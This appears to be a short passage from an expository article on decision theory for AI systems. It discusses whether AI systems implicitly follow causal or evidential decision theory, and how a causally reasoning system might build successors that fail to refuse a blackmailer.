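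It isn't clear which theory existing AI systems follow. Soares and Fallenstein wrote in 2015 that many narrow AI systems implicitly use CDT, through a standard tool called a decision network. The LessWrong commenter who wanted Topper to test EDT said that mainstream machine learning researchers assume EDT and take little interest in the debate. Bensinger sees no deep difference between a person designing an AI, an AI designing another AI, and an agent improving its own future reasoning. If that is right, a designer should also consider what her system will build. A system that reasons causally could build successors that handle later predictors well, but it would have no reason to make them refuse a blackmailer whose forecast is based on code written before the system made its first choice.
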